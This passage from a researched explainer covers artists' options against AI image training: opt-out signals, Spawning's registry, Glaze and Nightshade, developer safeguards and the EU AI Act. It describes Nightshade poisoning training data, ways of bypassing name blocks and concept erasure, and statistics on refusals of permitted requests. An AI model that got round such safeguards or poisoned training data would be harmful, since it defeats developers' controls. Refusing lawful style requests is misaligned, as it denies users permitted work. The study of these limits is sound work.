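User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /portfolio/
```

By the end of October, none of the four companies had said it was following the instruction. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year. Anthropic had begun building support but gave no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and promises support "in the coming months".

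Midjourney and Stability AI are not among the four firms backing the opt-out signal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta hasn't committed to it either. Abu-Fadel quotes Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive, who called the signal "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. Alex Springer of a publishers' coalition objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless the owner says otherwise.

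According to the same article, the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to a group of publishers' sites in 30 days, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That low share probably isn't evidence that the companies ignored the file, because a crawler can read it once and apply it to thousands of pages.

The IETF has not approved Kelley's draft. Its working group on AI preferences has spent longer on a common vocabulary, so that a refusal means the same thing to every developer. The September 2026 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has three categories: AI training, AI use and search. Its editors warn that the text does not reflect consensus and does not ensure that anyone follows a preference. According to its notes, the working group had already removed contested terms about AI output and isn't building technical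 enforcement.

### Spawning's registry

A registry lets artists list individual works instead of relying on whoever runs a website. In 2022, Spawning, a start-up founded by artists and engineers, launched Have I Been Trained?, a search tool that let people look for their pictures in LAION's data and add them to a "Do Not Train" list. That December, Stability AI said it would honour the list when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, and by March 2023 Spawning had counted more than 80 million works opted out.

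The promise covered one company's next model. It didn't change the versions of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded, and artists had no easy way to check whether the company kept its promise. Other developers were free to ignore the list.

Spawning also created ai.txt, a file that states whether developers may train on a site's content. As Liu and colleagues explain, a developer checks ai.txt when downloading a picture for training, not when a crawler first finds the page. An artist who changes her mind can therefore affect future downloads from an existing list of links, as long as the developer checks the file. Spawning has argued that ai.txt also works as an Article 4 reservation, which would give it legal force in the EU.

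### What artists know and can control

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share work online, two-thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. Over 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of that group said they would probably use it, even though 77% of them doubted that AI companies would respect it.

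Of 38 artists who had heard of the file and had their own websites, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over what the file contained.

The researchers recruited people through artists' professional networks, where AI is a frequent topic, so awareness may be even lower among artists in general. Some of the researchers also helped develop Glaze, a tool that alters pictures, which is a reason for caution about the survey's figures on Glaze, though not about its answers on robots.txt.

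The team then examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let users edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists on it had blocked AI crawlers. Squarespace offered a switch to block them, which 17% of its artists had turned on. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, offered neither option. Carbonmade blocked two AI crawlers by default.

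Those figures are from 2024, and hosts may have changed their settings since. They suggest that a hosting company's default affects more artists than any campaign to teach them about text files. Even organisations with technical staff often leave the default alone. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, found that 259 of the 509 sites it examined blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers it tracks.

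A site can also refuse to serve pages to crawlers, which doesn't depend on their cooperation. Liu and colleagues found this more effective than robots.txt, but it couldn't prevent training by Google or Meta. Google, for example, lets owners refuse training through a label in robots.txt, but it has no separate crawler for training, so a site can't block that crawling without also blocking Google's search engine.

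### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists who expect developers to ignore them can alter their pictures instead. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents had done something in response to AI art, and 71% of those had used Glaze.

Glaze makes small changes, called a cloak, that people barely notice but that mislead a model about the artist's style. Suppose Petrie wants to protect a new harbour scene. The program does the following:

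1. It chooses a very different style, such as thick impressionist oils.
2. It makes a temporary version of her harbour in that style.
3. It adjusts the pixels of her real picture until a neural network's numerical description of it is close to that of the temporary version.
4. It keeps the adjustments below a limit on visible change.

In symbols, the program looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

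$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta)\le p$$

where $x$ is her picture, $\Omega(x,T)$ the version in the other style $T$, $\Phi$ the network's description, $d$ a measure of how different two pictures look to people, and $p$ the limit. Someone who trains a LoRA on her cloaked pictures and asks for her style should get a recognisably different one.

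Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 artists about AI art and Glaze, a tool for disrupting style imitation. Both the artists' judgments and automatic scores showed that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time in normal conditions and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to counter it.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, disrupts a model's output for a particular word rather than protecting a style. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but a model trained on enough of them starts producing something else, such as a cat, when a user asks for a dog. This works because even a huge dataset has relatively few pictures of any one subject. In the developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt SDXL's output for a prompt.

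*Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a way to push developers towards licensing by making it risky to train on pictures used without permission. The paper thanks several of the artists suing Stability AI, including Karla Ortiz and Greg Rutkowski. Nightshade is a poor choice for an artist worried mainly about imitation. If Petrie used it on her lighthouse pictures, she might make a model worse at drawing lighthouses for everyone without stopping it from learning to imitate her teal seas.

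Independent researchers have found much weaker protection than the developers reported. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (presented in 2025), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools and concluded that imitators with modest skill could bypass all three. People who compared the results often rated imitations of protected art about as highly as imitations of unprotected art. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster and colleagues found that software could usually tell which pictures an artist had altered and undo much of the effect.

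The developers have improved their tools, but Petrie chooses her protection once, when she posts a picture, and an imitator who saves the picture can wait for a better way to defeat that protection. Glaze may still deter someone who won't make the effort, but Petrie shouldn't count on the cloak lasting when she decides whether to post a picture she would otherwise keep offline.

### What an opt-out can't reach

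Suppose Petrie takes every step available to her in December 2026. She reserves her rights in robots.txt, registers her pictures and cloaks all her new work. People can still imitate her in several ways.

An artist can opt her pictures out of training but not her style, which a model can still learn from admirers' imitations captioned with her name. Her opt-out doesn't cover those imitations because she doesn't own them, and Verma and colleagues estimate that a couple of hundred could be enough.

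She also doesn't control most copies of her pictures. The 300 shops that sell her lighthouse poster each have their own website and robots.txt. The Hamburg appeal court was willing to treat an agency's reservation as the photographer's own, but that helps only if the agency made one. Signals inside the image file work better here because, as IPTC points out, they stay with the picture when someone copies it. But a screenshot doesn't preserve them, and many sites strip them from uploads.

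Opting out doesn't undo past training. Developers can't simply remove what a finished model learned from one artist, and people who have downloaded Stable Diffusion can keep using it whatever its makers later promise. If an artist has already posted 20 years of work, opting out may protect very little of what makes her style recognisable. This limit matters less for an illustrator early in her career.

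An opt-out also doesn't stop a user from uploading an artist's picture as a style reference. Keller and Thomson's draft defines "AI use" as using a work that the user has not directly provided, so refusing AI use wouldn't cover an upload. The draft's definition of AI training does cover a user who trains a LoRA at home, but people who save pictures by hand may never look at a website's robots.txt. Glaze is aimed at those people, which is the best reason to use it despite its weaknesses.

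### Consent in advance

Many artists think the law should require developers to ask permission first. Copyright normally puts that burden on the person who wants to copy, and an opt-out moves it to the person who made the work. Stevens & Bolton's *AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the creative industries called this unfair and impractical during the British debate. The survey supports the complaint about impracticality in particular. If most artists have never heard of the file they are supposed to edit, a developer can't take their silence as agreement.

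Requiring consent in advance would also deal with the poster shops. A developer would need Petrie's permission wherever it found her lighthouse picture, so she wouldn't have to chase 300 websites. The requirement wouldn't protect her style, because a developer could still train on her imitators' pictures if the imitators agreed.

Developers reply that nobody could ask the unknown owners of billions of web pictures for permission. OpenAI also told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted works. That may be true, but needing the works does not justify using them without payment. The difficulty of asking so many owners is a stronger argument. German lawmakers gave a similar reason for requiring machine-readable reservations, which was that data mining is an automatic process and should be able to run automatically.

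Another reply is that a consent rule would favour companies that already have large picture libraries or the money to license them. Adobe could carry on with Firefly, while a university group or a small start-up might have to stop. The licence fees might also go mostly to stock agencies and publishers, and an illustrator whose client had bought all the rights would get nothing.

Those replies are much weaker when someone trains on a few pictures by one artist. A person who has collected thirty of Petrie's lighthouse pictures to train a LoRA knows who made them and can write to her for permission.

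## Rules and safeguards for model developers

A company that trains on billions of pictures can hardly ask every artist for permission, so it has to manage its legal risk in other ways. It can choose and license its data, remove duplicates, refuse some prompts and uploads, and check each generated picture before the user gets it. Most of these controls reduce the risk of copying particular pictures but do less to prevent style imitation, and some hinder people who are doing nothing wrong.

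### Choosing and recording the training data

A developer that stays away from pirate sites and paywalled pages avoids claims about how it got its data, like the one Anthropic settled over pirated books. Honouring opt-outs also leaves it with fewer pictures, but in the EU its right to copy works for commercial training depends on doing so. Users would hardly notice either step, though a model trained on fewer pictures may draw unusual subjects less well.

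A developer that records where each picture came from can later prove that it respected a reservation of rights, and can exclude an artist's work from its next model if she complains. But the same records help plaintiffs, and Midjourney has to give the studios' experts its training pictures and captions. Other companies may conclude that they should keep fewer records, which is a good reason to make some record-keeping compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works.

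### Licensing, and who gets the money

A licence removes most of the risk in collecting works and training on them, if the seller owns the rights. It doesn't make every output safe, because a contributor may have sold the library someone else's picture, or the licence may not cover copies that users generate.

Adobe promotes Firefly as a generator trained on licensed and public-domain material. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney, which contributors had used to make images they sold through Adobe's stock library. Buying from a library can therefore bring in styles that another company's model learned without permission. Firefly now also offers models from OpenAI and Google, whose training data Adobe didn't choose.

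Most licensing deals are between AI companies and owners of large collections. The picture library Freepik told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies at 2 to 4 cents per image. In September 2024 the film studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its films and television programmes for the studio's own use. The animators and designers who worked on a film have no automatic share in such a deal.

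Some individual artists get paid. Shutterstock, another picture library, shares part of its licensing income with contributors through a fund. In 2023 Adobe paid its stock contributors a bonus based on how many pictures they had submitted and how often those pictures had been licensed. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed pictures, says it pays according to how much a picture influenced each output.

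Licensing payments can be tiny. At Freepik's higher price, 300 of Petrie's pictures would bring in $12 before the library took its share. Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book, but it was facing statutory damages for piracy. Neither figure is a good guide to the value of permission from an illustrator whose name people type into prompts, since bulk deals price every picture alike. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) points out that artists whose work developers took from the open web usually get nothing.

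### Removing duplicates

Deleting repeated pictures before training makes memorisation less likely, which helps with two legal problems: outputs that copy a training picture, and the argument that the model itself contains copies. Lawful users lose very little, except when they want a faithful reproduction of a work such as the *Mona Lisa*.

Removing duplicate images from the training data has almost no effect on a model's ability to imitate Petrie's style, because her pictures of harbours, foxes and tram depots are not duplicates of one another. Software can also miss copies that look different, such as a photograph of a mug with her lighthouse picture on it.

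### Blocking artists' names

OpenAI has had the best-known rule on style. In June 2023 one of its lawyers, Che Chang, said the company would stop generating pictures in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary" (Eslinger, *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says*, 2023). The company still hoped to train on those artists' work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) confirmed that ChatGPT's new image generator would also refuse to imitate living artists' styles, and called this a "conservative approach".

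The exception for studios soon let users get around part of the rule. Hayao Miyazaki, Studio Ghibli's co-founder, was alive and 84 when users began turning their photographs into Ghibli-style pictures. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes the style as distinctly his, but users only had to type the studio's name instead. The Decoder found that ChatGPT refused some requests for Ghibli pictures and fulfilled others, and suspected that the warnings were an accident of the language model rather than a deliberate restriction.

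It is unclear whether the living-artist rule still applies. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the September card for version 2.5 mentions artists' styles. OpenAI's training site advises, but does not require, users to ask for "generic" designs instead of imitating existing artwork.

Other companies handle artists' names differently. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors to its stock library from using an artist's name, or phrases like "in the style of", in prompts, titles or keywords. Google's rules for its generative tools forbid infringing intellectual property, but a picture that shares only a style doesn't infringe. Midjourney's terms also forbid infringement, but the company has promoted a list of artists' names that its program recognises.

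Blocking artists' names does little to protect a company against copyright claims over style, since those mostly fail anyway. It is more useful when a name would make the model reproduce a memorised picture, and it makes it harder to accuse the company of trading on an artist's reputation. But it also blocks lawful requests. A teacher can't use the model to demonstrate how two illustrators handle light, and Petrie can't get a rough sketch in her own style.

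OpenAI's tests give some idea of how refusals affect permitted requests in general. They covered all its content rules, not artists' names in particular:

| Test prompts | Permitted requests refused without the chat model's refusals | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people trying to get round the rules | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Based on real-world use | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the first set, the extra refusals raised the share of cases with no prohibited output from 95.5% to 97.1%. A rule that seems harmless in ordinary use can therefore be quite imprecise in borderline cases, where requests about style tend to fall.

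Blocking names also doesn't reliably stop imitation, because a description may produce the same result. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that image generators often drew well-known characters from generic descriptions that didn't name them, and that rewriting users' prompts wasn't enough to prevent this.

Some researchers have instead tried to remove a style from the model's weights, a technique called concept erasure. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven such methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* and found that none fully removed its target. Erasure may still deter casual users, but a company shouldn't promise an artist that its model can no longer imitate her style. Neither method prevents someone from uploading her work or training a LoRA on it.

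### Checking uploaded pictures

Uploading an image is the clearest act of copying in the process. OpenAI checks uploads in ChatGPT Images 2.5 both on their own and together with the prompt. Checking them together would work well for copyright, because the same painting may be harmless as a style reference for a picture of a tram depot but risky as the starting image for a picture of a new lighthouse. However, the company describes the checks as protection against harms such as malicious edits of real people, not against copying.

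A provider could check for copyright by comparing each upload with a library of pictures that artists had registered, much as YouTube compares videos with files from copyright owners. The software could recognise Petrie's lighthouse but couldn't tell whether the uploader was Petrie, a licensed publisher, a parodist or someone planning to sell posters. Blocking every match would stop all four. Asking users to confirm that they have permission would take honest users a few seconds, but dishonest users would falsely confirm it.

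### Checking the output

Checking the finished picture catches problems that the prompt didn't reveal, as when "superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 in its standard mode, the picture check caught 87.3% of 685 prohibited outputs, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. These tests concerned rules on subjects such as violence and sexual content. The breakdown by policy for version 2.5 has no copyright category, so the figures don't measure how well OpenAI blocks infringing pictures.

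Copyright infringement is probably harder to check for. Software can spot a near-duplicate, but a picture can still infringe after someone has changed the medium, the colours and half the details. If the provider loosens the matching criteria to catch a watercolour version of Petrie's lighthouse, the software will also flag other artists' pictures of leaning lighthouses.

Even a filter with a small error rate can block many more lawful images than infringing ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 4 billion images that OpenAI's users make each week infringes, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. The filter would block 360,000 infringing images and about 4 million lawful ones each week, or about 11 lawful images for every infringing one. These rates are hypothetical, but the imbalance is hard to avoid when infringement is rare. A provider could reduce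 the effect on lawful users by warning them and showing them the matching image instead of refusing.

In the United States, failing to filter isn't enough to make a provider contributorily liable after *Cox*. Filters still reduce the number of infringing pictures for which a provider might be directly liable. But plaintiffs can cite filters as evidence that the provider controls what users make, as the studios did against Midjourney.

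OpenAI also adds invisible watermarks and information about origin to the pictures its models generate. These could help a buyer find out that a "Nora Petrie" print came from ChatGPT, but not whose pictures the model was trained on.

### Handling complaints

A complaint is most useful if it helps the provider prevent further copies as well as remove the reported one. When Petrie reports a generated copy of her lighthouse painting, the provider could add the painting to its output filter and check the training data for duplicates of it before training again.

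A developer has to separate complaints about copied pictures from complaints about style. Refusing a complaint risks a lawsuit, while accepting a bad one does the developer little harm, so it may be tempted to block whatever anyone objects to. Artists with persistent lawyers could then gain exclusive control over elements of style, such as teal seas, that no court would grant them. Publishing the reasons for each block and letting users appeal would help prevent this.

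### The EU's rules for developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these choices into duties. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duties took effect in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** they began to apply to newly released models.
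- **2 August 2026:** the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- **2 August 2027:** models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that a text-to-image model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The first Stable Diffusion may fall short, since its makers reported 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips, which at typical efficiency is about half the threshold. Large recent models are more likely to qualify. The guidelines don't bind courts.

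People who fine-tune a model rarely become providers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines suggest that they do so only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used for the original model. Training a LoRA at home uses far less, so the Act's copyright duties do not apply to the people who imitate individual artists most deliberately.

Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Its copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits them to:

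1. respect paywalls and avoid sites that authorities have recognised as persistent infringers;
2. follow robots.txt and other widely accepted opt-out signals when crawling;
3. take proportionate technical steps against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content; and
4. name a contact for copyright owners and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time.

The third commitment covers copied works, so a provider can sign the code and still offer Petrie's style. Communia (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final version dropped a measure aimed at memorisation in the model itself and kept only the safeguards on output. A company could therefore follow the code and still lose a case in Munich, where the court treated songs stored in the weights as copies. According to the code, following it doesn't amount to compliance with copyright law.

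The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Bria AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux. Midjourney, Adobe, Stability AI and Meta are not on the list, so they have to meet any duties that apply to them in another way.

A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict its model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). No fine over a copyright policy appears to have followed so far. Borak expected the office to begin with matters such as safety and security (*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, 2026).

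An artist can use the office's new complaint tool, though PPC Land explains that she has to identify herself so that officials can assess whether she has standing. A successful complaint might change a company's behaviour, but she would have to sue under copyright law to get any money.

### Three ways to divide the cost

Lawmakers who want to go further have three main choices, which differ in who pays and in what they would mean for people who imitate by hand:

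| Policy | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on human imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Leave style free and police outputs | Artists who lose work to lawful imitations; providers that run filters; users whose lawful requests the filters refuse | None |
| Pay creators through licences or a levy | Developers, and probably their subscribers through higher prices | None, and they may be paid too |
| Create a narrow right against AI impersonation | Sellers of imitations, and artists who have to go to court | None if they work by hand, but some risk if they use AI tools |

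Leaving style unprotected would keep copyright law as it is, but even a filter that blocked every copied image would not help an illustrator who loses commissions to generated pictures that imitate her style without copying her work.

Payments could compensate artists for lost sales without anyone having to trace a lost sale to a particular training picture. A licensing rule would require developers to get permission for the pictures they train on, so artists could refuse or bargain. A levy would instead charge every AI company a fee and share the money among creators, much as many European countries charge for devices that people use to copy music and films.

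The money from a levy would be hard to divide. A 5% levy on Midjourney's estimated 2024 revenue of $300 million would have raised $15 million, or $15 each for a million artists. If it went only to 10,000 artists whose names noticeably change a picture, each would get $1,500. The second method would pay the artists whom users imitate, but somebody would have to decide whose style a picture showed, and Petrie's admirers who also paint teal seas would have a claim too. Mistakes would matter less than under a property right, because an overpaid artist still couldn't stop anyone from painting.

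A right against impersonation, such as the one Adobe supports, would cost developers the least of the three. It would mostly help artists whose work buyers recognise and who can afford a lawyer. If it covered only deception, honest imitators would not be liable, whatever tools they used. If it also covered honestly labelled pictures that take sales from the imitated artist, an illustrator who used AI to finish a picture in a recognisable style could be liable, while one who painted it by hand would not be.

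A legislature could combine output checks, a levy and a right against deception without much conflict. Combining a levy with a licensing rule is harder. A levy normally pays artists for a use that the law allows without their permission, so someone like Karla Ortiz, who objects to the training itself, would receive money but lose the right to refuse.
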